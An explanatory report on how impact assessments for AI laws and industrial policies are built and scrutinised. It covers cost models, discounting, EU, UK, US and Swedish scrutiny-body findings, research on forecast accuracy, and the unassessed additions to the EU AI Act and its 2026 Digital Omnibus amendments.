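# The quality of evidence in impact assessments of AI laws and industrial policies

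## What an impact assessment contains and who checks it

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the European Commission's draft impact assessments. In March 2021 it told the Commission that the draft assessment for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, did not present the sources of its cost figures (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). The Board still let the draft go forward, and the Commission proposed the Act a month later.

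An impact assessment is an official document that sets out a problem, compares policy options and estimates their effects before a decision. Governments write them on subjects ranging from wet wipes to employment law, and now use the same methods to justify AI laws, the later loosening of those laws and public spending on AI. A law can still be good if its cost estimate was poor, but ministers and legislators knew less than the document suggested when they decided.

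### From problem to monitoring plan

Officials in Brussels, London and Washington follow much the same steps. The EU's manual is the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025).

An impact assessment first sets out what is going wrong, for whom, and why the market or existing law will not fix it. The first question in the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) for the AI Act is "What is the problem and why is it a problem at EU level?"

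The assessment then sets out a baseline, which is what officials expect to happen if the government does nothing new. This forecast can be wrong. The Commission gives the example of a rule that makes cars 10 per cent more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10 per cent. If traffic grows by 20 per cent, emissions end up about 8 per cent above today's level (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Comparing that result with today's emissions would make the rule look like a failure, even though emissions are 10 per cent lower than they would have been without it. Forecasting is harder for AI than for traffic because the technology and firms' own safety practices can change a good deal in the years it takes to pass a law.

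The options are the courses of action open to the government. They range from industry self-regulation, through standards that set a required result but let firms choose the method, to detailed rules and bans. If officials describe only one option seriously, they will have no serious alternative to compare it with later.

The Commission divides costs into direct costs, which follow from the legal text itself, and indirect costs, which affect other people through higher prices, weaker competition or forgone innovation. Direct costs include administrative costs, which come from supplying information, such as keeping a register of emissions. They also include adjustment costs, which come from changing the business itself, such as fitting filters to reduce emissions. Under an AI law, writing the technical documentation for a system would be an administrative cost, and retraining the system to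 make fewer errors would be an adjustment cost.

Benefits are usually harder to estimate than costs, because costs tend to fall on a specific group, while benefits spread across society and take longer to appear. Many benefits also have no market price, and the Commission asks in the toolbox what the monetary value of fundamental rights would be. Officials can survey people about how much they would pay for a protection, or they can describe the benefit in words and leave it out of the calculation.

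Officials then use the costs and benefits to compare the options. A strict cost-benefit analysis expresses every effect in money. Most Commission assessments combine sums of money with other quantities, such as tonnes of emissions, and plain description.

The last step is a monitoring plan, which sets out what data the government will collect once the law applies and what it would count as success. Without those data, no one can check the forecast afterwards. UK law often requires departments to carry out this check, but they left so many reviews undone that the Regulatory Policy Committee, the national scrutiny body, published a list of the outstanding ones, according to its *Corporate Report* for 2024–25. The Committee has since reported significant progress.

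### The standard cost model

For administrative costs, both the EU and the UK use the standard cost model, which is a short multiplication:

Administrative cost = (hourly cost of staff × hours per task) × (number of firms × times per year)

Firms would do some of this work even without the law. The share they would bear anyway is the business-as-usual factor, and officials subtract it:

Added burden = administrative cost × (1 − business-as-usual factor)

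Suppose a law makes 500 firms file a report on their AI systems twice a year, and each report takes 30 hours. An hour of staff time costs €40, which is €32 in gross pay plus the 25 per cent that the Commission adds by default for overheads. One report costs 30 × €40 = €1,200. The firms file 500 × 2 = 1,000 reports a year, so the administrative cost is €1.2 million a year. If the firms would have done 60 per cent of the work anyway, for their customers or under another law, the new law adds only the remaining 40 per cent, or €480,000 a year.

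When a law imposes several duties, officials do this for each one, add up the results, and subtract the cost of any duties the law abolishes.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The business-as-usual factor depends on what firms would have done without the law, which nobody can observe directly, and lowering it from 60 to 20 per cent doubles the added burden to €960,000. The number of firms is also a guess when a law regulates a market that hardly exists yet. The hours usually come from interviews, focus groups, consultants or expert judgement. To keep estimates comparable, the Commission tells its officials to assume a "normally efficient" firm and full compliance.

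The model covers little beyond paperwork. For example, the Commission does not count the cost of testing a product for a certificate as administrative, though that cost could be large for an AI developer. The UK government's *Technical Annex* on administrative burdens leaves out second-order effects such as changes in behaviour. So if a firm withdraws a product because the reporting is too much trouble, the model includes no loss, and the total falls because one fewer firm files the report.

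### Net present value, sensitivity and break-even

Costs usually come early and benefits late. Net present value (NPV) converts each year's benefits minus costs into today's money and adds up the results:

NPV = sum over all years t of (benefits in year t − costs in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, which sets how much less a euro counts for each year it lies in the future. The Commission recommends 3 per cent after inflation. At that rate, a project that costs €10 million now and brings in €2.5 million in each of the next four years has an NPV of −€0.71 million, although it pays back exactly what it cost. A project that costs €5 million and brings in €1.5 million a year over the same four years has an NPV of +€0.58 million.

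The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) gives the preferred option a net present value to society of −£351.1 million. The negative value means that costs exceed benefits among those officials could price. Any benefit they could not price counts as zero, however large it may be.

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating the result with other plausible inputs to see which ones affect it most. Changing the discount rate alone can change how the options rank. In an example from the Commission, three options each cost 100 at the start and pay back over the following seven periods. The option that pays back mostly towards the end ranks first at a discount rate of 1 per cent and last at 10 per cent.

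Break-even analysis is most useful when officials know a rule's costs but cannot price its benefits. They work out how much harm the rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost. If the reporting duty above costs €480,000 a year and a typical incident does €60,000 of damage, the duty breaks even if it prevents eight incidents a year. Officials still have to judge whether it would prevent that many, but people can debate that question more usefully than the value of an unpriced benefit.

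### Who checks the work

In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks impact assessments. It is part of the European Commission but works independently of the departments that make policy. It has nine full-time members: a director-general as chair, four senior officials and four outside experts. Members serve non-renewable three-year terms.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board judges the quality of a draft impact assessment and has no vote on the policy. It can give one of three opinions. A positive opinion lets the department proceed. A "positive with reservations" opinion lets it proceed if it corrects specific faults, according to the Board's *Annual Report 2020*. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise the draft and submit it again. After a second negative opinion, only the Commission Vice-President in charge of relations with the other EU institutions can put the proposal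 to the Commissioners, who may still adopt it. In 2020 an assessment on pay transparency received two negative opinions, but the Board made an exception, read a third draft and passed it early the next year.

In April 2026 the European Commission changed the Board's powers in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). The Board can still give any of its three opinions on major proposals, but it issues only recommendations on urgent proposals and on "targeted" ones, which adjust a law without significantly altering its aims. In the most urgent cases, the Commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive the normal procedure. The Commission must then publish an analytical staff working document no later than three months after the proposal that defines the problem and sets out the chosen approach and the key impacts, including costs and benefits.

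The Commission expects the Board to see a wider range of proposals as a result. Alberto Alemanno, in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), objects that the Commission itself decides which proposals count as targeted or urgent, and that the Board cannot question a claim of urgency. The wording of the reform supports him on urgency, since the Commission has to record its reasons and publish them with the proposal, but nobody outside the Commission reviews them. The new approach took effect at once, though the Commission is phasing it in. The European Commission's *Better regulation* page lists guidelines from November 2021 and the toolbox from December 2025. Both were still awaiting revision in the summer of 2026, according to *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society*, a statement from the EEB, a federation of environmental groups.

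The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee is more independent of government and has less power. Its eight members are independent experts from the private sector and academia, and their role is advisory. They rate an assessment green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose), and they grade some parts of it as good, satisfactory, weak or very weak. Before giving a red rating, the Committee normally sends the department an "initial review notice" listing the faults and gives it a chance to correct them.

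Since a 2023 reform, the Regulatory Policy Committee has reviewed assessments earlier, while officials are still choosing between options. Its red or green rating now depends on the reason for acting, the range of options and the case for the preferred one. The scorecard of expected effects gets only a quality grade, so a department can get a green rating even if its numbers are weak. In the Committee's *Direct versus indirect impacts* (2019), the threshold for a minor measure depends only on direct costs to business, so officials' own classification of costs also matters.

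A red rating does not stop a bill. The government introduced its Employment Rights Bill in Parliament without the required impact assessment and Committee opinion. The Committee could only publish a notice that they were missing, and it later rated the assessment red.

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews federal agencies' draft rules under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. OIRA can send a draft back to the agency. It does not review acts of Congress or state laws. A rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more counts as economically significant, and OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) marks which pending rules are economically significant. In 2025 President Trump extended the review to independent regulatory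 agencies, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out their duties. OIRA answers to the president, so its reviewers mostly serve the same administration as the agencies they review.

OMB's guide to the analysis is Circular A-4, issued in 2003. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of a draft revision, thinks research had advanced enough by 2023 to justify a substantial update. OMB published one in November 2023. It lowered the default discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent and, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes, dropped the 7 per cent rate that agencies had also used. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new text also allowed agencies to weight effects by who gains and who loses, and to take a global view of them.

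The revision lasted little more than a year. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025, OMB rescinded it in February, and the 2003 text is back in force. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has already returned from a discount rate of 2 per cent to rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The difference is large for slow harms. If a rule prevents $1,000 of damage thirty years from now, that benefit is worth $552 today at 2 per cent, $412 at 3 per cent and $131 at 7 per cent.

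### Four questions about the evidence

If an impact assessment gives a figure without a source, the figure may be right, but nobody outside the department can check it. The Commission requires its officials to document all their assumptions in an annex so that others can replicate the analysis.

An impact assessment can cite a sound study accurately and still mislead if the study does not measure what the assessment claims. A survey in which managers predict the cost of a coming law measures their expectations. A study of what firms spent on data protection can support a claim about the cost of an AI law only with an argument for why its findings apply to AI. This error is harder to spot than a missing source.

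The European Commission's own directorate for AI and digital industry commissioned the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), according to its title page. Companies that want a law changed also commission studies. Knowing who paid for a study doesn't show whether its calculations are correct, but the client chooses the question and often the assumptions. A figure deserves more trust when people with opposing interests have reached similar figures.

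Checking an assessment also means testing whether its conclusion holds under other plausible inputs. The invented reporting duty costs €480,000 or €960,000 a year, depending on a business-as-usual factor that no one has observed. If the duty prevents €2 million of harm a year, it is worth having at either cost. If it prevents €700,000, it is worth having only at the lower cost, so the decision depends on a guess about that factor.

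## How good impact assessments are in general

Scrutiny bodies find serious weaknesses in a large share of the impact assessments they read, whatever the subject. Researchers who used a checklist to review American and European assessments found basic items missing from many of them. Faults in an AI impact assessment are therefore less damning than they would be if assessments in other fields rarely had them.

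### What the scrutiny bodies find

The UK's headline figure looks the best. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments from the period since the 2023 reform. Of these, 116 (95 per cent) had a final rating of green, or fit for purpose, and 6 were red.

Only 70 per cent of the documents, about 85 of the 122, were rated green when departments first submitted them. The Committee issued an initial review notice for 28 per cent and immediately rated the other 2 per cent red because the department had already published them. About 31 documents passed only after revision.

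The colour rating does not depend on the scorecard of expected effects or on the monitoring plan. It is also not a verdict on the policy itself, as the Regulatory Policy Committee noted in its *RPC opinion* (2026) on the Financial Services and Markets Bill. Across the 122 assessments, the Committee graded 20 per cent of scorecards and 16 per cent of monitoring plans weak or very weak, which by its own definition means they give inadequate support for a decision. The share of scorecards graded higher, 80 per cent, is therefore a better starting point than 95 per cent for judging how good the UK's cost and benefit estimates are.

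Different parts of the same assessment can also receive different grades. In its opinion on a *duty to inform workers of right to join a union*, the Committee found the scorecard satisfactory, partly because officials were clear about their uncertainties, but found the monitoring plan weak.

The quality of impact assessments varies widely between departments. Half of the Home Office's first submissions were not fit for purpose, compared with 60 per cent at the housing ministry and one in seven at the Department for Transport, the best performer. These rankings are not very stable. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC compares the quality of impact assessments submitted by government departments* (2025), which covers 174 assessments since 2020, ranks the Department for Business and Trade joint first, with 79 per cent of its grades good or satisfactory. In the 2026 figures it is one of the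 two weakest departments, with 32 per cent of its grades weak or very weak. The 2025 ranking combines grades for four parts of each assessment, while the 2026 ranking combines grades for only two and includes departments with as few as five submissions.

The same 174 assessments show a decline over time. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) compares assessments from before April 2022 with those since April 2024. The share of good or satisfactory grades fell from 90 to 76 per cent for cost-benefit analysis, from 84 to 71 per cent for rationale and options, and from 75 to 59 per cent for wider impacts. Only monitoring plans improved, from 63 to 71 per cent. Across all assessments, 28 per cent of grades were weak or very weak. The Committee describes this figure as a share of assessments, but its post on departments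 makes clear that it counts individual grades. Each assessment gets four grades, so the share with at least one weak part could be much higher.

Since the 2023 reform, the Regulatory Policy Committee has been grading a different, earlier document, so the 80 per cent for scorecards in 2026 does not show a recovery from the 76 per cent for cost-benefit analysis. According to its *RPC publishes its corporate report for 2024 to 2025* (2025), the Committee handled 43 impact assessments under the old framework that year and 27 submissions under the new one.

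The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave negative opinions on about 40 per cent of the first-draft impact assessments it received, according to figures from 2023 cited in *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The Board mainly found fault with how the drafts defined the problem and how they assessed and compared options. On average, only 40 per cent of the Commission's assessments estimated costs fully, and officials quantified benefits even less often.

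Officials are not always to blame when an assessment considers few options. Bruegel points out that national governments or the European Parliament have often named the policy they want before the assessment begins, and that an international agreement can also limit the Commission's choices. Officials also have to include a growing number of checks, including on small firms, competitiveness and climate goals, and the documents now easily run to hundreds of pages. Bruegel asks whether the essential analysis has suffered as a result, but does not measure this.

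The Regulatory Scrutiny Board describes the quality of impact assessments more favourably than its rejection rate would suggest. It scrutinised 50 in 2023, and in the *RSB Annual Report 2023* its chair calls their overall quality positive and broadly unchanged from the year before. The difference may arise because a draft can be decent in most respects and still get a negative opinion for one serious gap. In 2024, an election year, the Board saw only three impact assessments and declined to draw any trend from them, according to the Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026). The Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a special chapter on the evidence behind impact assessments, which distinguishes observed data from opinion data and discusses the limits of opinion data.

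Sweden reports the worst results. The Swedish Better Regulation Council found only 41 per cent of the assessments it reviewed acceptable, after several years at around 60 per cent (*Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise*, 2026). The Council issued 252 opinions, more than in any earlier year, but it took up about the same share of cases as before (66 per cent), so a change in how it selected cases does not explain the fall. With that many opinions, the fall is also too large to be chance.

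### Why these rates are not comparable

| Body | What it judges | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Policy Committee | Case for acting and choice of options | After any revision | 95% fit for purpose |
| Regulatory Policy Committee | Case for acting and choice of options | First submission | 70% fit for purpose |
| Regulatory Policy Committee | Scorecard of expected effects | During scrutiny | 80% good or satisfactory |
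| Regulatory Scrutiny Board, via Bruegel | The whole draft | Draft as submitted | About 60% not negative |
| Swedish Better Regulation Council | The whole assessment | As referred | 41% acceptable |

The UK has three different results, depending on what the Committee looks at and when. Sweden's 41 per cent is more comparable to the UK's 70 per cent than to its 95 per cent, because the Swedish council plans to ask regulators to resubmit deficient assessments but does not yet do so. The table therefore does not show that British officials write impact assessments more than twice as well as Swedish ones.

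Even the figures for first drafts describe different sets of documents. The Commission writes full assessments mainly for proposals with significant effects, whereas the Swedish council covers several groups of regulators. Each body also applies its own standard, and they do not grade a common set of documents that would show how strict each one is. A trend in one body's figures is more informative than a difference between two bodies, as long as the body has not changed its method.

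The published rates cover only laws for which officials wrote an assessment. The Council of the European Union counts 48 proposals from 2025 that had been in the Commission's work programmes. The Commission supplied an impact assessment for 23 of them and a staff working document within three months for another 23. It also published 741 pieces of secondary legislation that year without impact assessments, though most were technical and routine. If officials skip the assessment when they are in a hurry or have little evidence, the published rates overstate the quality of the analysis behind EU law as a whole.

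A negative opinion from a scrutiny body can be an early sign of problems with the law itself. Bruegel gives the example of two EU directives, one on companies' sustainability reporting and one on due diligence. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board had reservations about the impact assessment for the first and twice gave the assessment for the second a negative opinion. It objected, among other things, to the burden on smaller firms and to size thresholds that differed between laws. The Commission proposed both directives anyway, in 2021 and 2022. In February 2025 it proposed to exempt smaller companies, align the thresholds and simplify the reporting standard. The Board had warned about all three issues. However, this is a single case, which Bruegel chose to show why the quality of assessments matters. A fair test would also include laws that worked well after a negative opinion.

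### Scorecard studies

Academic researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of whether an assessment contains what it should. They check each assessment against a list of items, such as a monetary estimate of benefits, a comparison with at least one alternative and a stated discount rate. Because everyone uses the same list, the results are easier to compare across agencies and years than the opinions of scrutiny bodies.

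Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, scored 74 analyses by the US Environmental Protection Agency from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations. More than 70 per cent gave no figure for net benefits, although such analyses are meant to compare benefits with costs. Many also lacked basic information about alternatives. Hahn and Dudley found no clear trend across administrations.

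Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed the wider literature in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* They concluded that economic analyses of US regulations often fell short of accepted guidelines and had not clearly improved over time. They also found little evidence that the analyses had much effect on decisions.

Cecot, Hahn, Renda and colleagues (2008) scored European Commission assessments from the early years of the system in *An Evaluation of the Quality of Impact Assessment in the European Union with Lessons for the US and the EU*, and found that quality rose with the expected cost of the proposal. This is consistent with the Commission's rules, under which officials are supposed to put more work into proposals with more at stake. If the pattern still holds, the assessment for a law as far-reaching as the AI Act should be better than the Commission's average.

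*Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall, 2013) draws on expert readers' scores, rather than yes-or-no checks, for the economically significant rules that US agencies proposed from 2008 to 2010. The readers gave each rule 0 to 5 points on each of twelve criteria, which covered how open the analysis was, how good it was and whether the agency seemed to have used it. Quality was generally low but varied widely. The analysis was much poorer for rules about how the government spends or collects money than for other rules.

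Ellig and colleagues also found that conservative-leaning agencies tended to produce better analysis under President Obama, and liberal-leaning ones under President Bush. Their explanation is that an agency close to the president's priorities can get a rule through with weaker analysis. The marks came from a project of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that is often critical of regulation, but this result reflects poorly on both parties. The finding is relevant to AI because AI laws and spending programmes have often been priorities of the governments behind them.

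All of these scores are based on checklists, which record whether an assessment includes a number but not whether the number is right. The earlier worked example assumed that a reporting duty would apply to 500 firms and take 30 hours per report. If the true figure were 90 hours, the estimate would be a third of what it should be, but the assessment would still get every tick for a quantified cost, a stated wage and a clear method. Officials who admitted that they had no basis for an hours figure would lose a tick. A department that knows the checklist can therefore raise its score by adding numbers, even unsupported ones.

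Grading on a scale deals with some of this, because an expert reader can mark down an implausible assumption. But readers with different views of regulation may disagree about what is plausible. Neither method shows whether high-scoring assessments make better forecasts. To find that out, someone has to measure what the law cost after it took effect.

### Forecasts and what happened afterwards

Governments review regulations much less often than they promise. UK departments normally have five years to complete a review. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, down from 47 in May. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, which had reported in May that new reviews were becoming overdue as fast as departments cleared old ones.

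The Commission carries out more evaluations, but many are poor. *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (Swedish Better Regulation Council, 2025) reports the Board's finding that their quality reached an all-time low in 2024. Many relied too heavily on opinions from small groups of stakeholders who had chosen to take part. Bruegel reports that the Board considers at most a third of evaluations good enough to inform the impact assessment for an amendment. The Commission also does not track its promised savings. It counts them when it makes a proposal, and some disappear during negotiations. According to the Council of the European Union, finance ministers asked the Commission in December 2025 to compare actual implementation costs with the initial assessments, which the Commission's own rules already require.

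Most of the evidence on accuracy therefore comes from researchers who collected individual cases. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) established the approach that later studies followed. It compared estimates of direct costs made before and after 28 rules took effect, mostly American rules on the environment and workplace safety. It counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25 per cent of it. By that standard, the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

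People often cite that result as proof that regulation turns out cheaper than governments expect. But Harrington and colleagues also split the total into its two parts:

Total cost = cost per unit × number of units

For rules from the two main agencies in the sample, forecasts of cost per unit (such as each factory that has to fit a filter, or each tonne of pollution that a firm has to remove) were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. Most of the error in total cost forecasts came from the number of units, because agencies had misjudged the baseline or had assumed full compliance when some firms did not comply.

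Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to fit a filter at €10,000 each, or €10 million in total. The filter does cost €10,000, but only 600 factories fit one, because some already had one and others ignore the rule. The actual cost is €6 million, so the forecast was two-thirds too high. But the rule also removes only 60 per cent of the expected pollution, so the benefit per euro is the same as forecast. In this case, the overestimated cost is no reason to think the rule was better value than expected.

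Cost per unit did tend to be lower than forecast for rules that put a price on pollution or let firms trade permits. These rules let firms look for the cheapest way to comply, and Harrington and colleagues think unexpected innovation explains much of the difference.

Later work also looked at benefits. In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the US Office of Management and Budget compared forecasts with outcomes for 47 federal rules. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 22, too low for 14 and about right for 11. The office concluded that agencies overestimate both costs and benefits, but benefits more often. Harrington (2006) re-examined this evidence in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* and agreed that both estimates tend to be too high, but found no clear bias in their ratio.

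*Ex-post Estimates of Costs to Business of EU Environmental Legislation* (Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006), a study of a handful of laws for the European Commission, also found that forecast costs were too high, often about twice the later estimate or more. In *Retrospective Cost Analyses of EPA Regulations* (Kopits, McGartland, Morgan and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make the same comparison for a few of the agency's own rules. They found some signs of overestimation but often lacked the data for a firm answer. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2014) reviewed the published comparisons and did not think they were strong enough to establish a general bias.

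Governments have therefore probably overestimated the total direct costs of environmental and workplace rules more often than they have underestimated them. The evidence for a bias in cost per unit is much weaker, and the studies disagree about whether the ratio of benefits to costs is biased. The samples are small and not random. They consist of rules that someone had gone back to check, which may be unusual. The later figures are also estimates, and they mostly leave out indirect costs, so a rule can have lower direct costs than forecast, such as for filters and paperwork, but still cost more overall.

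These results may also not carry over to AI. Many of the rules in these samples require equipment or cleaner processes, which often get cheaper once firms have to buy them. Much of the direct cost of an AI law is staff time for documentation, testing and risk assessment. That cost might also fall with practice, but studies of filters and solvents do not show whether it does or by how much.

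## AI laws made without a full assessment

Legislators added several important AI rules after officials had finished the impact assessment. In other cases, the government called a change too technical or too urgent to assess. American states mostly estimate only a bill's cost to the state government.

### Duties that legislators added to the AI Act

The Commission assessed the version of the AI Act that it proposed in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, then negotiated the text until December 2023. Both had agreed in 2016 to assess their own substantial amendments, but only when they considered it appropriate and necessary.

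One of their additions, Article 4, required every organisation that provides or uses AI systems professionally to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) states that this duty was not in the original proposal, so the impact assessment did not cover it.

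The Commission counts about 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI, and assumes that about 7,425 of them provide high-risk systems. The literacy duty therefore applied to about thirty times as many companies as the provider duties that dominated the 2021 cost estimates. The Commission estimated the literacy duty's cost at up to €1,000 per company a year when it proposed to abolish the duty in November 2025.

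The duties on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, also came in during the negotiations. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, noted at the time that the Commission's draft had not covered general-purpose AI, and asked for an impact assessment in full consultation with everyone affected. The federation opposed broad regulation of such systems, so it had an interest in delaying the rules. But national governments also wanted an assessment. The Council's plan of December 2022, reproduced in Futurium's *Council of EU*, would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had specified how in a separate legal act, based on a consultation and a "detailed impact assessment".

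The negotiators dropped that plan and wrote duties for model providers directly into the Act. These have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models also have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents.

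The assessment that the Council had tied to the separate legal act was dropped along with the act. No official estimate of the costs or benefits of the duties on general-purpose models appears to have accompanied the final text. The 2021 cost figures cannot substitute for one, because they concern high-risk systems with a known intended use, whereas a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of different products.

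Legislators had a good reason to add the duties. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the Commission's proposal, and a law on AI that ignored such models would have looked out of date on the day it passed. But this doesn't explain why nobody published even a rough estimate in the year between the Council's plan and the final deal.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, before most of the AI Act applied, the Commission proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main aim was to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, because the technical standards that tell firms how to comply were late and many countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to replace the literacy duty on firms with a duty on governments to promote AI literacy. Providers would no longer have to register systems that were used in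 high-risk areas but that they had concluded were not high-risk. The Commission expected the proposal to save €297 million to €433 million a year.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) had no impact assessment. The Commission explains that the amendments are technical and help to carry out rules already agreed at political level, and that there are "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

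The Commission's own rules make that last claim important. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, the toolbox requires an impact assessment when officials expect a major impact and whenever the Commission has a choice between options. The EU institutions have also agreed that proposals in the Commission's annual work programme should have an impact assessment "as a general rule", and the 2025 programme had announced the digital omnibus. A general rule allows exceptions, so the question is whether the Commission had real options.

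There were clearly several options for when the high-risk rules would start. The Commission wanted them to start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards or other aids were available, with a latest date for each group of systems. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, wanted fixed dates instead. Two telecoms associations wanted to wait until a year after the standards were in place. NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's call for evidence disputed the need for any delay. These options differ in how long firms have to prepare and how long the public goes without the new safeguards.

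The Commission could also have changed less of the law and explained it better. According to the staff working document, businesses and others repeatedly asked more for clearer guidance than for new rules. In a survey of signatories to the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early for the Act, 72 per cent said a central platform for guidance and compliance tools was the most helpful thing the Commission could provide. The Commission launched such a platform and promised many guidelines, but it did not test how much of the problem these would solve without new legislation.

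### What the working document covers

The staff working document came out on the same day as the proposal, so legislators had it from the start. The Commission's rules would have allowed a delay of up to three months. Officials calculate savings for five measures, giving the assumptions and formula for each, and admit that they have no reliable basis for calculating the costs of the others.

They deal with safety and fundamental rights in a few paragraphs. They expect no change in safety because the amendments would leave the Act's scope and substantive requirements as they were. They accept that the postponement could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but conclude that this is proportionate given the risk that the rules would be unworkable or extremely costly without standards. They do not estimate how many people the delay would affect or how much harm might occur in the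 meantime. In the proposal itself, the Commission does not mention that benefits could be delayed and says that it expects no change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights.

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Berlin think tank Jacques Delors Centre, argues that these were substantive changes to a recent political compromise, and that the Commission considered no other options and no negative effects. The second claim is slightly too harsh, since officials did mention the delay to rights protection and did compare it with keeping the old date, though without figures. The paper also names costs missing from the savings calculation. Authorities might have to spend more on enforcement if providers no longer registered the systems they had exempted, and companies that had already prepared for the original date might have to pay to adapt again.

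The Delors Centre also sees a legal risk. The EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but it expects legislators to have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. If a law weakens fundamental rights, legislators may have to show that less intrusive options were not feasible. A few paragraphs on rights might not be enough to show this. The Delors Centre is more worried about the parallel proposal on data protection, which would narrow the definition of personal data.

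*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, objects that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and made no proper use of the advisory forum for which the AI Act provides. EDRi wanted the Parliament to reject the whole proposal, so this is not a neutral account. Others could also take part in the Commission's evidence-gathering. The Commission reports 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. However, the spring consultations were about other initiatives and only had sections on simplification. The call for evidence covered the entire digital package and closed five weeks before the Commission published its proposal. Niestadt describes the consultations as quite brief.

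The Commission's best defence is lack of time, although it did not use this in its explanation. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending law entered into force six days earlier. If officials had spent even a few more months on an impact assessment, firms might have had to comply without standards or gamble on a later change in the law. But lack of time justifies skipping the assessment only for the postponement. The Commission could have proposed the new dates quickly and assessed the permanent changes, such as those to literacy and registration, in a separate bill.

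### What became law

The Parliament and the Council reached a deal in early May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) differs from the Commission's proposal in several ways.

| Subject | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
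|---|---|---|
| Start of rules for high-risk uses, such as in workplaces or policing | Six months after aids to compliance are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Twelve months after aids to compliance are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Governments promote it; firms have no general duty | Firms must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any level |
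| Registration of systems that providers have judged not high-risk | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act's main high-risk rules | Moves to the EU's machinery law |
| AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The law postpones the original start dates for high-risk rules, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The legislators turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones. Firms gain certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready early, and will start on the fixed dates even if the standards are unfinished.

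The legislators chose solutions on start dates, literacy and registration that the Commission had not proposed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there was nothing to compare. On literacy, they say in the law's preamble that "data indicates" an additional burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. In the working document, officials had reasoned that the duty costs larger companies more, because they have more staff to train. Both can be true if smaller firms pay less in total but more in proportion to their size, and an impact assessment should settle whether they do.

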